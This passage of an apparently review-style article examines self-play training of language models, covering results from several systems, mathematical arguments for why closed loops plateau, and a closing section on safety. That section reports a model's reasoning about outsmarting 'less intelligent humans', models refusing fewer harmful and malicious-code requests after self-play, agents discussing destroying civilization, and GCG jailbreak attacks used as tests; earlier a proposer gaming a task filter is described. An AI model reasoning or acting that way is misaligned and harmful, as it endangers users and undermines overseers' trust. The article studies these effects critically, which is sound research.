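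The task filter accepts a question for training only if a model can answer it from everything the proposer found, without searching. A proposer can still exploit this check. After reading five biographies, it could ask who was born first, which is easy to answer from those five pages but impossible for a solver searching all of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues therefore add four unrelated documents to the material used in the check.

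The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show how much the check matters.

| Version | Simple factual questions | Questions that need several facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Self-play with the check | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With the check and four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |

Access to a search engine helped when a checker confirmed that the question and answer matched, but added almost nothing without that check. Chen, Wang and Qu see a similar pattern across the papers they surveyed, with stronger self-improvement where the checks are stronger. But the checker in the search-engine trial was a 32B model by default, so the 7B model was getting help from a much larger one.

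The 7B model's average score across all seven tests rose from 41.5 to 49.5. The untuned base version gained far more, rising from 22.3 to 48.7, probably in part because it had to learn how to use the search tool. Gains were much smaller for models that started with higher scores. Search-R1, a 7B search agent already trained on human-written questions, rose from 53.9 to 55.7. Its score before self-play was already higher than the other two 7B models' scores afterward.

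Although the paper's title includes "without Supervision", the loop starts from 50,000 answers from public training sets. Some of these answers come from the training portions of two collections that also supply test questions, so they give the proposer information about the kinds of facts the tests are likely to cover. People don't have to write questions for this method, but it still depends on earlier human work.

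Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. With a fixed proposer, the 7B model reached only 44.2. Its solver soon answered about 90% of the practice questions correctly, but its scores on two held-out tests rose and then fell. When the proposer was trained too, the model kept improving over the 150 to 200 training steps, though more slowly toward the end. Lu and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to a limit of ten searches per question, but they report no run with a higher limit.

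The loop collapsed after a small change to the reward, in which the proposer received −0.1 instead of zero for each invalid question. The proposer's outputs became more random, and it almost stopped producing valid questions. Meanwhile, the solver's reward rose because the solver was practicing on the same old questions. The search engine was available throughout, so outside information alone doesn't keep a loop stable.

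### A plateau with all of Wikipedia available

*Dr. Zero* needs less human preparation. Its proposer starts from a Wikipedia passage, searches for related facts, and writes both the question and the answer. The proposer and the solver each train for 50 steps per round. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over the seven benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
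|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.6 | 37.2 | 36.0 |

Further rounds brought little or no improvement at either size. The 7B model's drop in round three is too small to count as a collapse. More than half of it comes from the model getting five fewer questions right on Bamboogle, a 125-question test.

This is the clearest evidence that outside material doesn't prevent a plateau. The loop stalled about as early as R-Zero did, even though it still had all of English Wikipedia to ask questions about. A technical fault may have contributed. The paper reports that text was converted into tokens inconsistently between searches, which made training unstable, especially for the 7B model.

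R-Zero did not match these results even with the same search tool. Its 3B model reached only 25.6, and about 96% of the questions in a sample from its proposer needed just one fact. *Dr. Zero* instead tells the proposer how many linked facts each question must involve. Removing the starting passage lowered the 3B model's score after one round from 30.4 to 24.5, although the proposer could still search.

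At its best, *Dr. Zero* nearly matched Search-R1, which scored 32.7 with the 3B model and 38.4 with the 7B model in the same comparison. Self-play thus replaced the human-written questions with little loss of accuracy, but did not make the models more accurate than training on those questions had.

### A small share of human examples

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) added human examples to R-Zero. Their system, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from the web, which gives it about 2,300 or 11,600 examples. The proposer sees up to five of them each time it writes a question, and the solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions of medium difficulty.

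The scores below are averages over nine tests. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full collection without self-play.

| Model | Before | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | General-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the data, the 8B model slightly outscored General-Reasoner, while the 4B model remained well behind. More than half of the 8B model's three-point lead over R-Zero came from two of the nine tests, AMC and GPQA-Diamond.

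The examples in R-Few seem to have kept the generated questions from degenerating. In R-Zero, a measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety.

Yu, Mou and colleagues found a similar effect before any training. When the prompts drew on a whole set of 175 human-written instructions, the generated queries had a Vendi score, which measures diversity, of 29.1. The score was 12 or less without examples, and the instructions themselves scored 20.0. A few human examples can therefore help a model generate queries that are more varied than the examples.

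R-Few ran for ten rounds, with a total of 100 solver steps. The paper claims only that R-Few delays R-Zero's plateau. The paper also lacks an important baseline, a model trained on the same 1% or 5% of examples without self-play. General-Reasoner gained only 6.1 points on the 8B model from the full collection, and a small sample might have provided much of that gain. Without the baseline, it is unclear how much of R-Few's advantage came from better self-play and how much from ordinary training on good questions.

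### Bugs planted in real software

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a 32B coding model by self-play on existing software projects. The model acts first as the proposer, then as the solver. As the proposer, it finds out how to run a project's tests, removes or reverts some of the code, and weakens the tests so they no longer detect the damage. As the solver, it is given the test requirements that the proposer removed and must repair the code to meet them.

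As in SPICE, the proposer has information that the solver doesn't, in this case the original working code. Every valid bug can be repaired by restoring that code. The system runs the tests to confirm that they pass on the original project and that some fail after the change. For each changed file, it checks that restoring the file makes at least one failing test pass. These checks provide much stronger verification than copying an answer from a document does.

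The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues describe the improvement as steady throughout training. For comparison, they trained a baseline version of the model on human-written problem descriptions and tests for the same projects. The self-play model stayed ahead of this baseline on both benchmarks, even though the benchmark problems are described in ordinary language and only the baseline had trained on such descriptions.

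That is the best comparison in this group because both methods had access to the same software. A solver trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs did worse than the full loop, which suggests that continuing to create new bugs had some benefit.

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty helped only slightly. Results were almost as good when the team ignored the solve rate and rewarded any bug that passed the checks. The instructions for making bugs mattered more. When simply asked to introduce a bug, the proposer settled on trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, even though it was working with real software. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and letting it also undo past changes from the project's history worked best.

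### Questions from a stronger model

The outside help can also be another model. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) uses a separate teacher model to write new problems aimed at the solver's weaknesses. This is closer to distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one, than to self-play. The solver can improve because the teacher already knows more, so the solver's progress is poor evidence of how far a model could get without such a teacher.

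However, a stronger question writer did not always lead to better results. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the fixed 32B proposer did worse than SPICE with all four models, and worse than the closed R-Zero loop with both 8B models. The 32B proposer had the same documents as SPICE but did not adjust its questions as the solver improved.

### Postponing a stall or preventing it

The trials ask for very different amounts of human material.

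| System and model | Material from people | Gain | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE, 4B | 20,000 documents without questions | 9.1 points | Solver still improving at step 640 |
| Search Self-play, 7B Instruct | Wikipedia and 50,000 answers | 8.0 points | Rising more slowly |
| *Dr. Zero*, 7B | Wikipedia | 6.8 points over simple retrieval without training | Flat after two rounds |
| R-Few, 8B | About 11,600 questions with answers | 6.8 points | Later plateau than R-Zero |
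| Self-play SWE-RL, 32B | Working software projects | 10.4 and 7.8 points | Steady improvement reported |

The gains were measured on different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but SPICE and R-Few can be compared on the nine tests they share. With the 4B model, SPICE averaged 51.4 and R-Few averaged 50.7 using 5% of the human data. With the 8B model, SPICE averaged 55.4 and R-Few 56.7. Plain documents therefore helped about as much as several thousand questions with answers, although SPICE also trained for more steps. Training on software projects requires no new questions, but someone has to set up the projects so that their tests will run.

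Outside material can also raise the level at which a loop stalls without making it stall later. That fits *Dr. Zero*, whose 3B model finished seven points above R-Zero with search but still leveled off within a few rounds. R-Few may have improved on R-Zero by stalling later, at a higher level, or both.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to keep training the open and closed versions well past the point where the closed one stalls. R-Few ran for ten rounds, and a decline could easily come later, since some of the loops that Wang and colleagues ran peaked as late as round nine. SPICE's 640 steps are more reassuring, but one of its closed baselines lasted just as long.

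Varying the amount of outside material would also help show why training stalls. If SPICE stalled sooner with 2,000 documents than with 200,000, that would suggest that the model runs out of things to learn from a given collection. If it stalled at the same point with both, the cause would more likely be the proposer, the reward or the repeated updates to the model.

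## Mathematical arguments for a limit on closed loops

If a closed loop meets a proof's assumptions, the proof can show what would happen if the loop ran longer than it has in any experiment. Theorists have offered four main reasons why a closed loop should stop improving: the verifier can't catch any more mistakes, training only strengthens answers the model already favors, the model reaches the target it is imitating, or repeated sampling loses rare cases.

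### A verifier that repeats its mistakes

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, study a simple form of self-improvement. A model writes many answers to a fixed set of questions, judges them itself, discards those it judges wrong and trains on the rest. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap = (accuracy of the answers that survive) − (accuracy of all the answers).

The accuracy gained in one round is then at least the gap minus any loss from imperfect training. Improvement therefore requires answers that vary in quality, a verifier that can distinguish better answers from worse, and training that faithfully reproduces the answers the verifier keeps.

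Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and its verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 66.7% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 26.7 points over the model's original 40%. A model that learns to copy the accepted answers exactly reaches 66.7%.

The effect of the next round depends on whether the verifier repeats its errors. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it accepts everything the new model writes, because the new model only writes answers that have already passed. The gap is then zero, and accuracy stays at 66.7%. If the verifier's errors are independent in each round, the second round raises accuracy to 85.7% and the third to 94.7%. Each round triples the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, because the verifier is three times as likely to accept a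 right answer as a wrong one.

A model could easily remove errors that vary from one judgment to the next by judging each answer many times and averaging the verdicts. The limit comes from the errors that remain after averaging. When Song and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models judge the same answers 64 times each, the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers. Repeated errors are therefore more realistic than varying ones, at least for those models.

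The measured gaps were also much smaller than in the example. On grade-school word problems, the 7B model started at 53.2%, and filtering added 0.7 to 7.4 points, depending on how the model judged its answers. When the team repeated the process with models from 7B to 72B, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. The 7B and 14B models gained more in the first round than expected from the gap, but only because they learned to put their answers in the required format.

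A task that is easy to check in principle may still be hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, yet of the four Qwen2 models tested on small puzzles, only the 72B model benefited from filtering, which raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. On trivia questions, filtering barely helped models of any size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either.

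One way around the limit is to combine checks that make different mistakes. With Qwen2-1.5B, two ways of judging gave gaps of 5.3 and 2.8 points on their own, and accepting only answers that passed both gave 7.7. A stronger judge also helps, but when a 72B model judged a 7B model's answers, pass@k at large k still fell over the rounds, as it had when the 7B model judged itself. It did not fall with true labels. Song and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the model settling on wrong answers that the judge accepts. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found a loss of variety over 15 rounds of their basic loop even with correct labels.

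Song and colleagues kept their questions fixed, but a proposer could reopen the gap by writing new questions on which the solver makes mistakes it can still recognize. However, a model may fail to check its answers correctly on the harder questions, where it most needs to improve. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports such a case with logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. A 4B model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but without true labels it struggled with puzzles of six to eight. Models of 12B or more came closer to the results of training on true labels. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a proof that the verifier's accuracy limits how far such a process can go.

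### Strengthening the answers a model already favors

A second argument concerns what a model can learn from its own confidence. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "sharpening" for training a model to almost always give the answer it already rates highest. In the version the paper analyzes in most detail, the rating is the probability that the original model gives to the whole response.

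Sharpening can help because a model doesn't always produce its most likely response. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three continuations are equally likely after A, so each response that starts with A has probability 0.2. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that response has probability 0.36. A model that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A and therefore doesn't produce the most likely response. Finding the most likely long response can be extremely hard, although computing the probability of any one response is easy.

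The benefit depends on the model's most likely response being a good one. Huang, Block and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks by sampling 50 responses and keeping the most likely one. This often beat picking the most likely token at each step, so the models' confidence contained useful information about which answers were right.

They also prove how expensive sharpening can be. Their coverage coefficient is the average, over questions, of

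1 / (probability that the original model writes its favorite response).

If that probability is 0.5 on half of the questions and 0.001 on the other half, the coefficient is (2 + 1,000) / 2 = 501. They construct a family of models for which any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient. Halving the share of questions on which the method may fail quadruples this minimum. A method that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes need fewer samples, but only if the family of models has additional structure.

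That theorem limits how efficiently a model can reach its favorite answers. The limit on ability comes from the target itself, which is defined as the model's own favorite answer. Once the model nearly always writes that answer, it remains the favorite in the next round, and more sharpening changes almost nothing. A wrong favorite therefore stays wrong, as the wrong majorities did in the ten-question example.

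The analysis fixes each question's favorite answer at the start, but in actual training, as with TTRL, practice on one question can change the model's favorite answer on a different question. Sharpening therefore explains well why self-made rewards run out, but it doesn't give an exact ceiling for a real model.

### Reaching the reference answers

SPIN has the clearest stopping point, because it trains the model to imitate a fixed set of answers. Chen and colleagues describe each iteration as a search for a score that is higher, on average, for reference answers than for the previous model's answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The first makes up 70% of the reference answers, but the model writes it only half the time. A score of +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second averages 0.4 on the reference answers and 0 on the model's, so the difference is 0.4. When the model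 writes the first answer 60% of the time, the difference drops to 0.2. At 70%, any score has the same average for both sets of answers, so the model has nothing left to learn from comparing them. This is one possible reason why SPIN's gains shrink.

Li, Zhang and colleagues show that several related methods all reduce some measure of the distance between two distributions of answers. Standard SPIN, for example, reduces the KL divergence. Their analysis also covers methods without reference answers, in which a judge compares pairs of the model's answers. The judge's preferences guide training, so the model can move past human examples but will also learn the judge's mistakes.

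The proofs assume that the model can represent the target distribution exactly. Li, Zhang and colleagues also measure convergence using an average of the models from all iterations, while a developer would normally use only the last one. Their analysis is therefore compatible with SPIN's scores falling in later iterations, as they did in the SPACE experiments. They add that some reference answers may be worse than the model's own, in which case moving toward them does harm.

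None of this limits Absolute Zero, because its solver only has to match Python's output, and it can keep doing so on programs harder than those people have written.

### Losing rare cases

The fourth argument comes from research on models that train on text written by earlier models. The best-known account of the resulting decline, called model collapse, is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). According to *Language Generation with Replay* by Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), a model trained this way can lose the tails of a distribution, meaning its rare cases.

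Sampling alone is enough to cause this. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of a model's texts, and the next model trains on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample, common phrases become more or less frequent by chance, but a lost phrase can't return. The probability that two random texts differ then falls by an average of 1% per generation. After 100 generations, it is down to about 37% of its original value, and it keeps falling toward zero.

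The result is very different if developers keep the original texts and add new ones to them, as *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proposes. Suppose each model trains on the whole pool and then adds 100 texts to it. A phrase in the original sample always stays in the pool. Each new batch also has less effect than the one before, because the first makes up half of the pool, the second a third, and the third a quarter. The expected loss of variety totals only about 0.6%, even over infinitely many generations.

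Fresh outside data can also correct a model that has already drifted, even if its share of the training data shrinks toward zero. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) show this in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* with a model that mixes its own distribution with an outside one in each round. If the outside share is α, a fraction 1 − α of the remaining error survives that round. With outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to 1% of the original after 99 rounds and keeps approaching zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half of the original. The result depends on the sum of the shares over all rounds, so a small share of human examples, as in R-Few, isn't necessarily too little.

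Racca and colleagues find that reusing a model's own output is not always harmful, even in the worst case. In their setting, a learner sees examples from an unknown language in a collection and must eventually produce new valid sentences, while an opponent mixes the learner's earlier outputs into the examples. If some fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection, this interference makes no difference. If the number needed may vary between languages, the learner can succeed on some collections only without the interference. But producing new valid sentences is a much weaker goal than solving harder problems.

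Selecting which texts to keep can also change the outcome. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained two 7B models on their own text for ten generations. They measured how consistently similar meanings appeared in similar sentence structures. Without selection, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the texts did not prevent the fall, but keeping the 70% that a larger model scored highest on comprehension tasks did, so the benefit came from the choice of texts.

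A verifier in a self-play loop selects answers in a similar way, so it protects some rare answers but not others. If only one answer in a group of 16 is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.87, and training strongly favors it. Now suppose all the answers are right, but the solver uses an unusual method only 1% of the time. A group of 16 has an 85% chance of not including that method. When the method does appear, it gets no more reward than the usual one, so the verifier does nothing to stop it from disappearing.

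Keeping old problems and proofs can slow this kind of loss. STP retrained its solver on all the correct proofs it had collected, which is similar to training on the growing pool of texts. This preserves methods the solver has already found but can't supply new ones.

### What computation can add

All four arguments seem to follow from a more general principle, that a closed loop has no source of new information. Its formal basis is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can't reveal more about X than Y does:

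I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures the information that one variable gives about another. For example, if a model's training text doesn't reveal who won yesterday's football match, no amount of self-play will. Wang and colleagues use an information-theoretic argument of this kind to explain why a closed loop can't add information on its own.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that this principle misses much of what a learner gains. Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of board games and learned them by playing against itself. A short program can specify the rules and the training method, so by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond them, even though it plays better than any person.

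The usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence of the rules at once. The fact that 8,633 = 89 × 97 is not new information to such an observer, because it follows from arithmetic, but it is useful to a person or model that hasn't done the calculation. Huang, Block and colleagues make a related point about sharpening, which improves a model by making knowledge it already has easier to reach.

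Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for observers with limited computing power, which they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Among all the models that can run within a given budget, they choose the one that minimizes

(length of the model) + (average number of bits needed to describe the data with the model's help).

The best model has the smallest total of its own length and the bits still needed to describe the data. Its length is the epiplexity, the amount of structure worth learning, and the remaining bits measure what still looks random. Suppose three models have lengths of 10, 200 and 1,000 bits, and leave 1,000, 300 and 250 bits of data to describe. The totals are 1,010, 500 and 1,250, so the second model is best, with an epiplexity of 200 bits and an apparent randomness of 300 bits.

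By this measure, a page of repeated text has little structure or randomness, while a list of random passwords has a lot of randomness but little structure. Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules govern cells on a grid, can have a lot of structure. An observer with enough computing power would apply the rules, but a limited one does better by learning to recognize the patterns that form and how they move. Computation can thus produce structure worth learning from a very simple starting point.

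Self-play can use calculations that are much easier in one direction than in the other. A proposer can multiply 89 by 97 and ask the solver to find the factors of 8,633. The proposer knows the answer without solving the problem, and anyone can check the solver's answer by multiplying. Absolute Zero similarly runs a program and asks the solver for an input that gives the observed output. A closed loop can therefore generate hard problems with reliable answers. If the numbers are too large, however, the solver will never find the factors and will learn nothing from the problem.

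This objection doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, as Zenil and colleagues also emphasize. The inequality rules out learning facts about the world that are missing from the data. It has little bearing on mathematics or games, where the rules determine the answers and the difficulty is working them out. Zenil and colleagues would not call a loop with a proof checker closed, because the checker can prove the model wrong. In their view, the loops at risk are those in which one model sets the problems, answers them and judges the answers.

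### Measuring learnable structure in self-play

Epiplexity could in principle show whether a proposer is still giving its solver something to learn. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried this on Absolute Zero's tasks in their ICML position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They trained a model on a set of generated problems and added up how many more bits it needed to encode each token when it first saw the token than after training. If four tokens take 5, 4, 3 and 3 bits at first and 3 bits each after training, the epiplexity estimate is 3 bits.

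Liu, Qi and colleagues first compared problems from three proposers, using models of different sizes as the learner. Stronger proposers produced problems with more learnable structure. Induction problems, which ask for a whole program, had much more of it than the other two kinds. The estimated amount of learnable structure rose with the size of the learner and then fell, which they attribute to the larger models memorizing the problems. The value of a set of problems therefore depends on which model learns from it, and a proposer that suits one solver may not suit another.

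They then ran Absolute Zero's training method on a 3B model for nine iterations. The table shows the estimates in thousands of bits.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 76 | 77 | 459 | 460 | 77 | 77 | 462 | 77 | 474 |
| Abduction | 49 | 49 | 49 | 163 | 50 | 178 | 181 | 183 | 49 |
| Deduction | 146 | 156 | 149 | 157 | 45 | 45 | 152 | 152 | 160 |

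The solver's reward rose on all three tasks over the same iterations. Liu, Qi and colleagues conclude that rewards can improve while the amount of learnable structure fluctuates wildly, and that Absolute Zero's method has no mechanism to keep that amount growing.

There may be a simpler explanation, which is that the fluctuations come from the measurement rather than from the proposer. For each task, the estimates fall into two narrow groups, such as 76–77 and 459–474 for induction, with nothing in between. The procedure trains the learner for several passes over the data and takes the estimate from the pass with the lowest combined cost. The estimate grows with every pass, so if two passes have nearly the same combined cost, a slight change in the problems can change which pass is chosen and make the estimate jump.

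Liu, Qi and colleagues propose three conditions for a loop to keep improving:

- **Improvement in every role.** Setting and checking problems must be easier than solving them, and a better solver must in turn lead to a better proposer and verifier.
- **Growing capacity.** The model needs more parameters, or more computation per answer, as the problems become richer.
- **A search for outside information.** The proposer must look for new material that suits the solver's current weaknesses, rather than keep drawing on a fixed collection.

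The conditions are plausible, but the experiments don't test them, since no run met all three and none showed that a loop fails when one is missing. Accepting the third condition also means accepting much of the case against closed loops. Liu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity "isn't yet widely validated" and can't replace tests of accuracy, because a model may learn structure that doesn't help with the task. Finzi and colleagues give the same warning about their measure.

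### What an exact verifier changes

An exact verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, as Lean does with proofs of a given statement. It removes the first limit, which was on filtering. In the example with 40% accuracy, every surviving answer would be right, and the verifier would have no mistakes to repeat. The reward also no longer depends on how often the solver gives an answer. If the solver gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 5% of the time, sharpening leads to the wrong answer, but an exact verifier rewards only the right one. SPIN's stopping point doesn't apply either, because the solver isn't imitating reference answers.

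Training can still damage the model. Song and colleagues' guarantee of improvement holds only if the gap is larger than the loss from imperfect training, and a verifier does not control that loss. Lin's models collapsed even though a program checked every answer, a result that does not follow from any of the four arguments. Rare methods can also disappear even when every rewarded answer is correct.

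The remaining limit is the number of attempts a solver needs to find a right answer. A solver that succeeds with probability p needs an average of 1/p attempts to earn its first reward. If a proof requires three ideas, and the solver independently has a 1% chance of thinking of each one, it needs about a million attempts. If a proposer first sets three easier problems that need one idea each, the solver needs only about 100 attempts at each to find the idea, and can then learn it. This saving in attempts is the strongest mathematical reason to expect self-play to succeed where plain practice stalls.

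This works only if the proposer finds the right easier problems, and none of these theorems guarantees that it will. A reward based on the solve rate favors any problem of suitable difficulty, whether or not solving it helps with harder ones. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the proposer that couldn't see the unsolved theorems had this weakness.

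## Unsafe reasoning and weakened safety training

Self-play can change a model in ways that its mathematics and programming scores don't show. Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a self-play loop that rewards only correct answers doesn't train them to refuse. The evidence that self-play makes models less safe includes a widely noticed anecdote from Absolute Zero and a few sets of measurements, which deserve much more weight than the anecdote.

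### One passage from Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues published reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B that they call an "uh-oh moment". At training step 132, while planning a convoluted Python function whose output would be hard to predict, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The model was probably acting as the proposer, which designs hard problems, but its role isn't labeled in the published figure.

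The passage comes from step 132 of a planned 500. Zhao and colleagues write only that such text appeared "occasionally" and that they saw "several instances". They give no frequency and no comparison with the untrained model. With 64 proposals per step for each of the three kinds of task, the model would have written about 25,000 proposals by then, so such text could be very rare.

The proposer's instructions also encouraged this kind of language. They call for a program that requires "deep algorithmic reasoning", describe the task as an "I.Q. test" for a "test subject", and list difficulty among the criteria. The model added the machines and the less intelligent humans, but the prompt already contained the idea of defeating someone. The passage is a reason to look for unsafe reasoning in self-play, but it is very weak evidence that self-play causes it.

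### Safety tests before and after self-play

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of the four Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues had trained and released. These were a general-purpose model and a coding model, each at 7B and 14B. The tests included HarmBench, with 400 harmful requests, and SALAD-Bench, with more than 21,000. They also tested the coding models on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious programs.

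Every model became less safe after self-play. On HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, a smaller share of answers counted as safe, and the coding models refused fewer requests for malicious programs. The team then trained the two 7B models with Absolute Zero for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, although the self-generated problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

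Extra safety training after self-play repaired little of the damage. It raised the 7B general-purpose model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-play. These percentages are consistent with HarmBench's 400 requests, which would make the gain 13 requests.

The safety scores could have fallen because self-play made the models better at answering rather than less inclined to refuse. All four started as base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chat assistants. A base model may ramble in response to a harmful request, and a judge would probably count the rambling as safe. Self-play teaches the model to give complete answers, which could lower its score even if it is no less inclined to refuse. The RedCode-Gen result is harder to explain this way because that test counts refusals.

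Shao and colleagues also tested two systems that started from models with more training as assistants. AgentGen trains a 70B Llama model on planning tasks in generated environments, and SEAgent trains a computer-use model on tasks chosen based on its recent failures. Both models became less safe. SEAgent's model explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but did neither afterward. This loss of safe behavior is clearer than the loss in the Absolute Zero models, but of the three systems, only Absolute Zero is clearly self-play.

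A model can also become less safe without any change to its weights. In one experiment, a 480B Qwen coding model built up a written record of strategies from earlier software tasks. With that record in its prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Adding an instruction to treat the record only as a reference raised the rate to 66.9%. Some unsafe behavior may therefore depend on the prompt as well as on training.

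### Isolated groups of agents

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the much broader argument that a group of AI agents cannot keep improving itself, stay cut off from outside input and remain safe all at once. The team overlaps with the one that ran six self-play methods for 15 rounds.

Their experiment ran two kinds of system for 20 rounds each, both with Qwen3-8B agents. One followed *Dr. Zero* and trained both a proposer and a solver. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory. After each round, the team attacked the models with GCG, which adds text designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. Shao and colleagues used a different test, mostly making harmful requests without such added text.

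In the proposer-solver system, attacks succeeded more often as training went on, and the average harm rating rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores also fell on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the memory system, resistance to attacks weakened more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster. The models were already vulnerable at the start, since a rating of 3.6 is well above the midpoint. The proposer-solver system also may not have been fully isolated, because *Dr. Zero* relies on searching Wikipedia and Wang and colleagues don't say whether they removed the search tool.

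The paper also describes posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some agents developed a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined a discussion of how to destroy human civilization. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how common such posts were. They show agents influencing each other through conversation, which is very different from a loop that updates a model's weights.

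Wang and colleagues support their claim with a mathematical argument that treats the safety standard as an ideal distribution of safe outputs. By the data-processing inequality, isolated agents can't gain information about that standard. But the inequality doesn't imply that they must lose any, since agents that never changed would satisfy it without loss.

Showing that safety declines takes a second step. As in model collapse, the texts sampled in a round may not include a rare kind of safe output. Wang and colleagues then assume that when the training data contain neither a behavior nor anything similar to it, the next update tends to make that behavior rarer. The assumption is plausible for refusals in a mathematics loop, where harmful requests almost never come up, but most of the conclusion follows directly from it.

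The paper's measure of safety also counts a loss of variety as a loss of safety. Suppose the ideal model uses two polite refusals equally often, and the trained model uses one 99% of the time and the other 1%. The trained model never gives a harmful answer, yet its divergence from the ideal rises from 0 to 1.61. The theory therefore doesn't prove that harmful answers must become more common, and the "always" in the paper's subtitle is too strong.

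### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the reward covers only correctness and formatting. In Absolute Zero, a wrong but well-formatted answer earns −0.5 and a badly formatted one earns −1, so refusing to answer always earns a negative reward. Training on thousands of problems scored this way could make the model more willing to answer anything.

Self-play may also make a model forget its safety training. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training has a shallow effect on a model and that later training easily erodes this effect. Absolute Zero has no penalty for drifting from the original model. However, Zhao and colleagues started from base models, so the Llama model probably had no safety training to forget. In that case, forgetting can't explain its "uh-oh" passage.

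The proposer's competitive instructions are a better explanation for that passage. They are a less obvious cause of the HarmBench results, because those tests don't involve outsmarting anyone. To cause those results, the instructions would have to change how the model behaves on unrelated requests.

The passage may also come from pretraining. Stories and online discussions about machines outsmarting people are common, and a base model can imitate them without any self-play.

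| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness alone | Compare refusals with other skills that the loop never practices | Refusals fall while the other skills hold up |
| Forgetting | The same comparison | Refusals and the other skills decline together |
| Competitive instructions | Repeat the loop with neutral instructions for the proposer | Hostile passages become rarer, and safety scores fall less |
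| Text from pretraining | Give the proposer's instructions to the untrained model thousands of times | Similar passages appear about as often as after training |

The last experiment takes little compute. If the untrained model writes such a passage once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

None of these experiments would show whether self-play is worse than other training. Testing this requires training a copy of the model on problems written by people, with the same reward and number of steps. If the copy becomes equally unsafe, the proposer is not the cause. Shao and colleagues compared the Absolute Zero models only with their starting points, so the decline they found might be a general effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.

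### Self-play that rewards safety

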